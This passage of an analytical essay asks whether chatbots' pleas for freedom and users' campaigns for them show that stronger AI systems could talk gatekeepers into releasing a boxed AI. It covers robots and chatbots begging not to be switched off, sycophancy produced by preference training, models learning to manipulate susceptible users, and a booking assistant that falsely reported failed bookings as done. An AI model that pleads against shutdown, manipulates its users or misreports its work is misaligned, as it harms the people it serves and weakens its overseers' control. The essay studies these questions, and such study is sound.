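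Finally, if stronger systems would sway users much more but gatekeepers lack the tendency to be swayed, the AI would gain many campaigners but no one who could release it. The campaigners might put pressure on the company, as the users of GPT-4o did, but that is a different route out of the box from persuading a gatekeeper.

An advocate of the argument also has to decide whether the personas were already agents pursuing their own survival, as Lopez suggests. If they were, the episodes show how far a weak system gets when it tries. If they weren't, a system with a plan might get much further. Either account can be reason to worry, but an advocate can't cite the personas' scheming as evidence and also claim that scheming has yet to begin.

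The premise about stronger systems is the most natural of the three, and it has some support. *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) describes the experiments on policy views and charitable donations in which AI beat expert human persuaders. But Clara Collier, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argued in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED* that raw intelligence may not be what limits success at persuasion. She compared persuasion to bioengineering, where cleverness does not replace slow experiments. A commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* added that people evolved to persuade one another but not to do mathematics, so a machine may have less room to improve on us at persuasion. The same commenter then doubted this, because language models already persuade fairly well.

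The stronger system might also use a different method. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that, unlike with a salesman, it would usually be in our interest to believe what a powerful AI told us, and the difficulty would be noticing the rare occasion when something was off. A gatekeeper who had trained himself to resist an AI like Charlotte would get little help from that training against a system that had been right about everything for a year. But if this is how a gatekeeper would fail, we can learn little about it from the love affairs and spiral manifestos.

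Both sides have mostly impressions about whether gatekeepers share the tendency. One commenter on blaked's post thought that AI safety researchers would become addicted faster than other people, because many are socially awkward and all of them find AI fascinating. But to a commenter on the persuasion essay, engineers and security experts seemed surprisingly resistant. Most of the people this commenter had seen declare love for a model were older, and about four in five were women.

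blaked is the best single case for the premise, since he had the knowledge and the fear that one would want in a gatekeeper. If such people were immune, an account like his would be very unlikely. But a few susceptible engineers among the many who talk to chatbots would be enough to produce one, and anyone with such a story had an interested audience on LessWrong. His account is good evidence against immunity and weak evidence about how often a chosen gatekeeper would give in.

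### Talk of takeover that comes from fiction

Sceptics often reply that a persona's threats and plans come from science fiction. The training data contains many stories in which an AI deceives its makers and seizes power, so a model playing an AI will produce lines from those stories. Charlotte's "new world order" is an obvious example, and blaked thought so too. Lopez found personas writing plans for a successor to human civilisation, and called the attempts very silly.

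The reply is right about motives. A model that has read those stories, and whose instructions call it an AGI, would probably talk about taking over whether or not it had any such aim. These speeches are therefore almost no evidence of a plan.

The argument from weaker to stronger systems, however, starts from the premise that the systems had no plan. It depends on the text's effect on the reader, and a borrowed line can move a reader as much as an original one. Charlotte's plea for freedom and its threat to rule the world were both stock scenes. blaked had seen *Ex Machina*, a film in which a man helps an AI escape and it leaves him locked in, and he later recalled that something he had said to Charlotte was close to a line from the film. The plea worked on him even though he knew how that story ended. Charlotte's boast about manipulating people, another stock line, brought him to his senses.

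## The case that people supplied the mind themselves

A plea copied from science fiction can only move a reader who believes someone is making it. On one deflationary reading, readers supply that someone themselves, by imagining a mind behind fluent first-person sentences. This is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human-like thoughts or feelings to something because it behaves in a human-like way. If anthropomorphism explains the advocacy episodes, we can learn a good deal from them about people but very little about how persuasive the machines were.

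### From ELIZA to LaMDA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built ELIZA, probably the first chatbot, in the 1960s. It searched each typed sentence for keywords and applied simple rules to them. In its best-known role, as a psychotherapist, it mostly turned people's own statements into questions, yet people confided in it. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He came to regard users' belief that ELIZA understood them as "powerful delusional thinking" (quoted in Peters, 2026, *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*). Later writers called this tendency the ELIZA effect.

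ELIZA is the clearest evidence for projection because the program was so simple. It followed a few keyword rules, it had no goal, and nobody had trained it to please. If it could still make people feel understood, then feeling understood is almost as likely without a mind at the other end as with one, so that feeling is weak evidence of a mind.

Google gave Blake Lemoine much the same answer in 2022, when it dismissed his claims about LaMDA as anthropomorphism, as Pass recounts in *The LaMDA Moment*. The linguist Emily Bender told the Washington Post that we had built machines that produce words mindlessly but had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Writing three years later, Pass has more sympathy for Lemoine. Google had designed LaMDA for open-ended, human-like conversation, and its statement to him that being turned off would be "exactly like death" was harder to dismiss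 than an older chatbot's canned reply. Pass still considers such statements poor evidence, since developers shape these models to suit human preferences.

Lemoine's questions also helped produce LaMDA's claims to sentience. He asked whether it wanted more people to know that it was sentient, which assumed what he hoped to find out. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong post, argues that a model picks up clues about the conversation its user wants and then provides it. The post quotes a Reddit user who had a psychotic episode after adopting the working premise that a chatbot was conscious: "I was asking leading questions, and it kept giving back leading responses."

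The comparison with ELIZA is limited because ELIZA's replies contained little beyond people's own words, whereas LaMDA's added new content. Lemoine's leading question may have supplied the premise, but LaMDA responded with a fear of death and, by his account, a request for an attorney that he had not written.

### How many people see a mind in a chatbot

Peters's summary of recent surveys, that most participants called ChatGPT conscious, sounds stronger than the evidence behind it. For one of these surveys, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) questioned 300 US residents and counted anyone who allowed some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences, including people who thought it very unlikely. Anthis and Ladak (2024) asked a nationally representative sample more directly and found that in 2023 one in five US adults believed some AI system was already sentient.

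The newest survey, run by YouGov in May 2026 for the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have social or emotional exchanges with AI. Of 1,000 adults who have such exchanges, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. Peters counts "it cares" as an indirect attribution of consciousness, because caring normally presupposes feeling, though neither statement mentions consciousness. Multiplying 27% by 36% suggests that about one in ten adult internet users in the US thinks AI cares about them.

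These answers don't necessarily express beliefs. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the words "it is conscious". Some people give the answer they think the survey expects, some show loyalty to an online community, and others play along as they would with a cartoon character. Such motives are unlikely to lead someone to spend $1,000 on a computer. Acceptance, which means treating a claim as a premise without believing it, is more likely to lead to action. Someone might, as a precaution, act as if a chatbot were conscious. A person can also sincerely deny that a chatbot has feelings and still feel guilty after insulting it. An employer who asked prospective gatekeepers for their opinions would not learn about that guilt.

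Heavier users do seem to attribute more of a mind to chatbots. In Colombatto and Fleming's survey, frequent users attributed more experience to ChatGPT. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, a companion app. The Replika users rated their chatbot's sentience at 5.43 on average and the ChatGPT users at 2.14, a large gap of about 1.1 standard deviations. But people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to choose a companion app and talk to it for hours. To test whether the conversation itself changes people's views, researchers have to assign participants to chatbots instead of letting them choose.

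### Robots that ask to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested whether a robot's plea affects people's decision to switch it off. Each of 85 participants, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities and playing a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For a randomly chosen half, the robot objected, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot did not object.

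The robot had no mind with which to persuade anyone, since the researchers had scripted its lines and an experimenter in another room chose when to play them. But participants in both groups were equally prone to anthropomorphism, and almost nobody acted on it without the robot's plea. The plea presumably worked because people projected a mind onto the robot, but the difference it made counts against the claim that the episodes show projection and not persuasion.

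The robot had joked and talked about itself with half the participants and been strictly businesslike with the others, but this made no significant difference to how many left it on. Among those who switched it off despite its objection, the ones who had met the businesslike version hesitated longer, 14 seconds on average compared with 6. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression these participants had formed of the robot. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to go against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or worried about pressing the wrong thing, and neither motive requires believing that the robot has feelings.

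Horstmann and colleagues had only given people the option of switching the robot off. In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in advance that they must switch Nao off at the end of a task. When the task ended, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." A third of the students, 35 of them, left it on. The study had no comparison group with a silent robot, so we can't say how many of the 35 would have done so anyway, though the single case in the earlier experiment suggests not many. Students who had supervised the robot left it on about as often as those who had worked with it as equals.

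These 35 students next did exactly what a laboratory would want an uneasy gatekeeper to do. They told the experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, that they did not want to switch the robot off or did not know what to do. The experimenter assured them that switching it off was safe and would not harm the robot, and they then did so.

Pressure from a person in charge appears to outweigh sympathy for a machine fairly reliably. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck, a researcher in human-robot interaction, participants were told that switching off a cat-like robot would erase its memory and personality. The robot begged them not to, but they all switched it off. IEEE Spectrum reported that they took almost three times as long when the robot had seemed clever and agreeable. Accounts differ on whether they had a choice. *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots*, in Popular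 Science, says a scientist forced them to do it, while IEEE Spectrum says they could have left the robot on. Horstmann and colleagues describe two harsher experiments. In one, every participant gave a robot what they believed was the maximum electric shock when the experimenter urged them on. In the other, every participant smashed a small robot with a hammer when told to.

In the newest version, people are given a safety reason to comply. For *When a feature becomes a bug*, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues (2026) asked 519 people to imagine that the manufacturer of their home robot wanted them to reset it because a defect might endanger the household. In the scenario, the robot pleads with them and reminds them of their time together. Participants rated their willingness to reset it from 0 to 10, and the published statistics imply an average of about 8.4. Willingness was lower among people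 who scored higher on an anthropomorphism questionnaire and higher among those more interested in how systems work. More empathetic people expected to feel worse about resetting the robot but were no less willing to do it. All of these answers are predictions about an imaginary robot, which people may find easier to reset than a real one in front of them.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder model

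The robot experiments last minutes, whereas Lemoine and James talked to their chatbots for weeks or months. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a trial much closer to that length, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, and had each talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

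Every participant talked to a version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers varied its warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. At the warmest setting, they added the full vector, and the model joked, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the person. Subtracting the full vector made it cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five warmth settings. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could remember earlier chats.

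After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer versions scored 11 points higher on a 100-point scale measuring whether AI seemed conscious to them. They scored 4.9 points higher on a combined measure of belief that AI really is conscious, which included whether it feels emotions, pleasure and pain. Most participants in the trial still believed that AI isn't conscious. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth had no detectable effect on belief that AI really is conscious.

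One result looks like pure projection. Among people whose model kept no memory of them from one day to the next, those with a warm version still rated it 13 points more personalised than those with a cold one.

But the trial also shows that the machine's behaviour matters. Random assignment gave every version a similar mix of people, so the differences in belief came from how the model talked. Nobody had instructed the model to argue that it was conscious, so these differences were not the result of a persuasive effort. Developers who train a model to be warm for commercial reasons could unintentionally shift their users' beliefs in the same way.

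The shift is modest, however, and a change in belief does not necessarily change what people do. At the end, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. This was the closest the trial came to measuring a sacrifice, and on average participants with warmer versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with colder ones. People became most attached to a moderately warm model, and the warmest one put some of them off.

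### Help for a being in trouble

Projection explains why someone might think a chatbot has a mind, but not why they would act on that belief. If one in five American adults believed in 2023 that some AI was sentient, tens of millions of people did, and hardly any of them hired a lawyer to represent an AI.

The reader who objected to Lopez's comparison with parasites attributed the users' odd messages to misguided altruism, and would have posted the same messages if convinced that they would help a sentient being. On this account, the users are wrong to believe they are helping a sentient being, but their motives are fine and their reasoning from that belief is mostly sound.

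This explanation differs from projection because it concerns the step from belief to action, wherever the belief came from. It also differs from manipulation, since it doesn't require that anything in the system, or in how its text spreads, exploits the user. The explanations can be combined. A person might project a mind onto a chatbot, hear from it that it is suffering, and then act out of ordinary decency to help it.

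A person's motive affects what would change their behaviour. An altruist should stop on learning that the chatbot has no mind, and James did stop once he recognised his own story in a newspaper. Someone moved by guilt or affection might well continue after the same news. An altruist should also be open to other ways of protecting the AI. If a gatekeeper is worried that the AI will be deleted, a promise to keep a copy of its weights might satisfy them as well as releasing it would, but the promise would matter less to a gatekeeper who enjoys being the AI's only friend.

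The word "misguided" implies that the users are wrong, and Peters reports that most specialists in AI and consciousness see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious. A commenter under *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, whose company was studying the question, thought it was much more open. In the company's experiments, suppressing the parts of a model's internal activity associated with deception made the model more likely to say that it had experiences. The post's author replied that AIs might be conscious, but that conversations with random users did not make them so, and that a model helping with geometry homework was probably just as conscious as one announcing that it had awakened.

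If the author is right, someone who campaigns for an "awakened" chatbot could be correct that it deserves concern but believe it for the wrong reason. Text that describes suffering and includes a plea for help will attract helpers whether or not the chatbot suffers, so the plea is weak evidence even if some AIs do suffer.

Even if concern for a boxed AI were warranted, it would not settle whether to release it. A vet owes a quarantined dog decent treatment but still keeps it confined, because its capacity to suffer has no bearing on whether it has rabies. Warranted concern would, however, make it harder to defend a crude rule for gatekeepers, such as ignoring every plea, because the rule would also dismiss true pleas. Someone other than the gatekeeper should probably investigate them. Pass points out that in 2022 Google was the only institution that could judge a claim about its own product,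 and calls for outside bodies and for companies to work out their responses in advance. Lemoine says his superiors laughed at him, and he went public. A gatekeeper who can take such a worry to someone who will investigate it has less reason to act alone.

### Gatekeepers project too

Defenders of the susceptibility reading can reply that explaining a tendency doesn't remove it. They can argue that Lemoine, James and Weizenbaum's secretary all supplied a mind where there may have been none, and that a gatekeeper, whose job is to read fluent first-person text, could be expected to do the same.

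People do tend to attribute minds to machines, and nothing in the experiments suggests that liking technology protects them from this. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, the robot's plea delayed participants who were enthusiastic about technology and had no clear effect on the others, although the difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance. Enthusiasm is different from expertise, but Lemoine and blaked had both. An engineer's habits of mind may help a little, since people in Hromatko and colleagues' study who liked to understand systems were somewhat more willing to reset the robot.

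This tendency is only weak evidence that people would release a boxed AI, though. Participants who spared the robot only had to leave it on. Opening a box takes a deliberate act, usually against instructions, and none of these experiments required one. They are better evidence about people who decide when to shut a system down, where the main worry is that they will fail to act. Even so, the students who balked in Őrsi and colleagues' experiment complied after brief reassurance.

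Something also seems to stop most people who sympathize with a machine from acting on its behalf. About a third of the students who heard a robot plead would not switch it off at first, whereas the cases Lopez found amount to perhaps one ChatGPT user in 190,000. The two figures measure different things, and many people who acted for a chatbot never posted about it, but the gap is far too wide for these facts to explain all of it. Most people who feel for a machine presumably don't believe in it enough, or find helping it too much trouble, or mention it to a friend who talks them out of it. A laboratory can strengthen some of these restraints, but it can also weaken them, for instance by having one person work alone with the system every day.

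If almost everyone anthropomorphises, learning that a few users did so tells us little new about gatekeepers. But it also means that gatekeepers very likely share the tendency, and an employer could not hope to find many candidates without it. Nor would a questionnaire reliably identify those few. In Hromatko and colleagues' study, after accounting for the other factors, anthropomorphism scores explained only about 4% of the remaining variation in people's willingness to reset the robot.

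## The case that user ratings selected flattery

Users may imagine the mind behind a chatbot's words, but developers shape how it talks, partly by asking people which replies they like. Because people tend to like agreement, training on their choices can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or the user's interests. On this deflationary reading, ChatGPT encouraged James to build it a home because encouraging replies had scored well in training, which had never scored it on escaping.

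### From raters' choices to a chatbot's habits

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good replies. Then comes reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Human preferences usually enter in three steps:

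1. People read two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer.
2. A separate reward model learns to give each reply a score that predicts those choices.
3. The developer trains the chatbot towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point.

In the most common version of step 2, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

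P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

With no gap, raters are split evenly. A gap of 1 means that they choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time.

For step 3, let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives reply y to some message, p(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reply's score and λ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the p that maximises

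Σ p(y) r(y) − λ Σ p(y) ln(p(y) ÷ q(y))

The left-hand sum is the average score. The right-hand sum, known as the KL divergence, is zero if training has changed nothing and grows as the new model moves away from the old one. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − λ ln(p(y) ÷ q(y)) must have the same value for every reply. Setting this value equal for a flattering reply F and a plain reply P, and rearranging, gives

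p(F) ÷ p(P) = (q(F) ÷ q(P)) × exp((r(F) − r(P)) ÷ λ)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by exp(reward gap ÷ penalty strength). Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are flattering before training, which is odds of 1 to 9. With a reward gap of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.5, the multiplier is exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds become 7.4 to 9, and the share of flattering replies rises to about 45%. Halving the penalty strength to 0.25 would raise the share to about 86%.

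Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can produce this. If they chose the flattering reply only 55% of the time, the gap would be 0.2, and training with a penalty strength of 0.1 would multiply the odds of a flattering reply by 7.4. But if raters preferred the plain reply by a gap of 1, training with a penalty strength of 0.5 would cut flattery from 10% to 1.5%.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) measured how often scores favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training just described.) For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30 to 40% of the questions. When the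 researchers picked the top-scoring reply from increasingly large pools of candidates, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. A model that had gone through the full training was more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

These questions had right answers, which a reward model can learn to favour. Nobody has a verified answer to whether a chatbot is conscious, so the scores may favour agreement with the user more often on that question, though the experiment can't show this.

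Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement. An agreeing reply can feel kinder, even to someone who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may have made the same mistake as the user. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens with a thumbs-up button. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

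### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI said the update made the model flatter users and also led to it "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. It also says that the chatbot's memory of past conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

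The automated tests looked good before the launch, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small share of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It launched the update because users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how users showed their liking for a version of ChatGPT called HH. Four employees said that when OpenAI tested several candidate versions, people preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going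 and validated people in over-the-top language, but OpenAI launched it on the strength of the test results. OpenAI's most vocal users complained immediately, and staff who examined HH concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI's published guidance was that its models should not be sycophantic, so the company evidently did not intend to train a model that flatters users. This fits the deflationary reading, but it is hardly reassuring about how well developers control what their training produces.

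Return rates can favour flattery even if nobody trains on them. If flattery brings people back, a company that builds several versions and keeps the one people return to most will tend to keep a more flattering one. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that its goal was not to hold people's attention, but that it did track whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. James came back every day for weeks, so he would have looked like a satisfied customer on this measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October an urgent internal message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

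HH can explain few of the advocacy episodes, because it was available for only a few days. Lopez dates the sudden rise in Spiral personas to the start of April, before HH came out, and James began his long conversations in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored, fits these dates better. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic versions and report that the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

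OpenAI's explanation covers only HH. OpenAI says the withdrawn update introduced the thumbs signal, so that signal probably didn't make GG flattering. GG's flattery might have come from raters' comparisons in earlier training, or from the habit of choosing between versions by how much users liked them.

### What earns approval

Experiments since then leave little doubt that people approve of flattery, though by a modest margin. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people giving advice did. The models also took the writer's side in about half of 2,000 Reddit forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

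In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version afterwards rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved of their behaviour, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across this and two experiments with imagined quarrels, people rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the sycophantic chatbot.

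Flattery seems to work even on people who don't believe the machine has a mind. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how far people's judgement of the quarrel shifted between replies that sounded warm and human and replies that sounded neutral and mechanical. Telling people that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not protect them. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. So a gatekeeper who no longer anthropomorphised the boxed system at all, and saw it as an impartial instrument, might be more open to flattery as a result.

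These experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model: an ordinary one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy first, one told to be mildly sycophantic and one told to be extremely sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the extremely sycophantic one 9%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or worked on emails with one of the four versions. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

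The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test, so there may have been little approval left to gain. People seem to mark a chatbot down for contradicting them more than they mark it up for extra praise. Either tendency would make training reward agreement over disagreement. But this difference suggests that the pressure to flatter weakens once a model is agreeable enough, and that ratings alone need not push it towards ever more extreme flattery. With about 50 people per version in each task, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

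Users' tastes also differ. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose which to keep talking to.

In that experiment, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one of the three. They were more likely than people who chose one of the other two to say that their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

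Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for more serious effects in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. An automated system rated each conversation on its potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. In those conversations, the chatbot seldom invented things outright. More often, it validated what the user already suspected, the user built on that, and the claims escalated.

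The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did the few in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. In one group of about 50 such cases, the beliefs included AI consciousness and corporate abuse, and users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements. But when people had sent a message the chatbot wrote for them and then regretted it, the ratings were well below average. Users give a thumbs-down for harm they have noticed, so someone who has just become convinced that a chatbot is a captive mind may well give the conversation a thumbs-up.

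A developer doesn't have to pass these preferences on. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts written to elicit replies that take over the user's judgement. Choosing the reply it scored highest, out of up to 32, didn't much change how often this happened, and the users' own ratings would have been a worse guide.

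### Approval and release

The training objective contains a score for the reply and a penalty for drift. Copying a model's weights, hiring it a lawyer or buying it a computer changes neither. Such training could reinforce text about freedom only where the reader approved of it, as James, who already wanted to free ChatGPT, presumably did.

If a gatekeeper told a sycophantic model that the box must stay shut, the model would probably praise that policy. If so, the episodes reflect what the users wanted to hear, and we would see much the same episodes whether trained gatekeepers were easy or hard to persuade, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

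*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta trained a model partly on a direct sign of user approval, the heart reactions that people gave to replies from the company's chatbot. People gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

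It also began saying goodbye more often. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes ended conversations the user had barely begun. A system trying to win an ally would have no reason to do this. HH, which OpenAI had chosen partly because people came back to it, dragged conversations out instead. In both cases, the model's habits followed the measure its developer had used.

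The flattery account explains why chatbots encouraged their users better than it explains why they pleaded on their own behalf. When blaked changed the subject, Charlotte went back to its imprisonment. A model trained only to please him would have let the matter drop. LaMDA, by Lemoine's account, asked for an attorney. Stories about captive machines and the way both men had set up the conversation explain such pleas more naturally than ratings do. Ratings may explain why the chatbot rarely discouraged a user who had taken up the theme of captivity.

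### Selection without intent

The resulting habits can still be harmful even though nobody aimed at release, because training can discover what works on a particular kind of person without anyone intending it. In the clearest demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement.

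Even when only 2% of users were of the second kind, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them in the harmful behaviour and gave everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions originally hinted that these users were gullible or dependent, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint and left other cues.

The formula for preference training shows how this can happen, because each message has its own reward gap and messages contain clues about who wrote them. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that flattery starts at 10% and the penalty strength is 0.5, and that the gap is +1 for 2% of users and −1 for everyone else. Flattery rises to 45% for the small group and falls to 1.5% for the rest, so the overall rate drops from 10% to about 2.4%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that training had nearly solved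 the problem.

Williams and colleagues had this difficulty with real tests. Their manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings but backfired in others. In one case where it backfired, a booking assistant had learned to say that a failed booking had gone through. After the researchers used another model to filter its training data, it stopped doing this but began to talk customers out of travelling.

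The experiment used only simulated users, however, and some were set up in advance to reward harmful replies. Its models were also tiny by present standards. It shows what such training can do if susceptible users exist and leave clues, but it provides little evidence of how many there are or whether any deployed chatbot has learned to identify them. Meta's trial involved real people, but it found a generally more cheerful tone and larger gains in some kinds of conversation, which is far from showing that the chatbot targeted individuals.

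The deflationary reading is right that user approval can account for much of the encouragement without any wish to escape, but the reply is also right that harmless-looking ratings can produce behaviour tailored to a susceptible minority. GPT-4o also gained defenders who later campaigned to keep it, and we don't need to suppose that it was trying to recruit them.

Applying these findings to gatekeepers requires a further inference. In the experiments on quarrels, flattery mostly reinforced a view that suited the person, and in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions the sycophantic versions changed people's opinions no more often than the accurate one did. A gatekeeper starts out believing that the box should stay shut, so agreement would strengthen that belief unless the gatekeeper was already wavering or took particular pride in being able to tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

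A gatekeeper's working conditions could make this worse. Williams and colleagues point out that a model normally has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A gatekeeper who talked to the same system every day, and whose approval was used to train it, would be in the same position as the simulated users in their study. A laboratory can avoid this fairly easily by never training the system on its gatekeeper's ratings.

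OpenAI's decision to launch HH is also a small piece of evidence about people who control an AI's release. Some of the testers, whose job was to notice problems with the model, were uneasy after talking to it. The people who approved the launch relied on figures showing that other users liked it. HH's effect on users helped to get it released despite the testers' doubts, although HH did not persuade anyone at OpenAI to release it.

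## The case that operators and users chose what the rest of us saw

Before a chatbot's plea for freedom reaches the public, people have usually written the prompt, chosen one reply from several, cut the conversation to a readable length and decided to publicise it. Operator curation is prompting, selection or editing of this kind by whoever runs or publishes a chatbot. On this deflationary reading, curation makes chatbots look more purposeful and persuasive than they are, because readers credit the machine with decisions that a person made.

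### Prompts that supply the character

blaked's one-line prompt had made Charlotte both an AGI and an ideal girlfriend before the model wrote a word. He later suspected that "AGI" had done much of the work, by making clever replies more likely and telling the character from the start that it was an AI. The prompt can't explain everything, though. A sceptical reader who tried similar prompts on ChatGPT got a wordy assistant that kept offering to help.

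Users also keep steering the model after the first prompt. When Charlotte talked about manipulating people but declined to give a reason, blaked asked himself what excuse would make a confession the most likely next line of the story. He typed that they weren't online, so there was no need for censorship, and Charlotte replied with the boast about AI supremacy. Anyone who saw only the boast would attribute the scheme to the model, unaware that blaked had deliberately prompted it.

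On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, owners prompt their agents through files. An agent here is a language model set up to act without step-by-step instructions, for instance by posting. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how these files set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, although some owners leave more up to the agent than others. An owner who writes that an agent longs for freedom will probably get posts about longing for freedom without writing any of them.

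### The best of several drafts

Most chatbots will write another reply to the same message if the user asks. Suppose that one reply in twenty is striking and that the drafts are independent. Someone who reads a single draft has a 5% chance of seeing a striking one. For someone who asks for twenty and keeps the best, the chance is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. The effect grows over a whole conversation. Five striking replies in a row would turn up about once in 3.2 million conversations without selection, but about 11% of the time with twenty drafts of each.

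Selecting replies also reduces what a reader can learn about the chatbot. If one chatbot writes a striking reply 5% of the time and a much better one does so half the time, a single unselected striking reply is ten times as probable from the better chatbot. If the publisher picked the reply from twenty drafts, it is only about 1.6 times as probable. A reader who doesn't know how many drafts the publisher discarded can therefore conclude very little about the chatbot.

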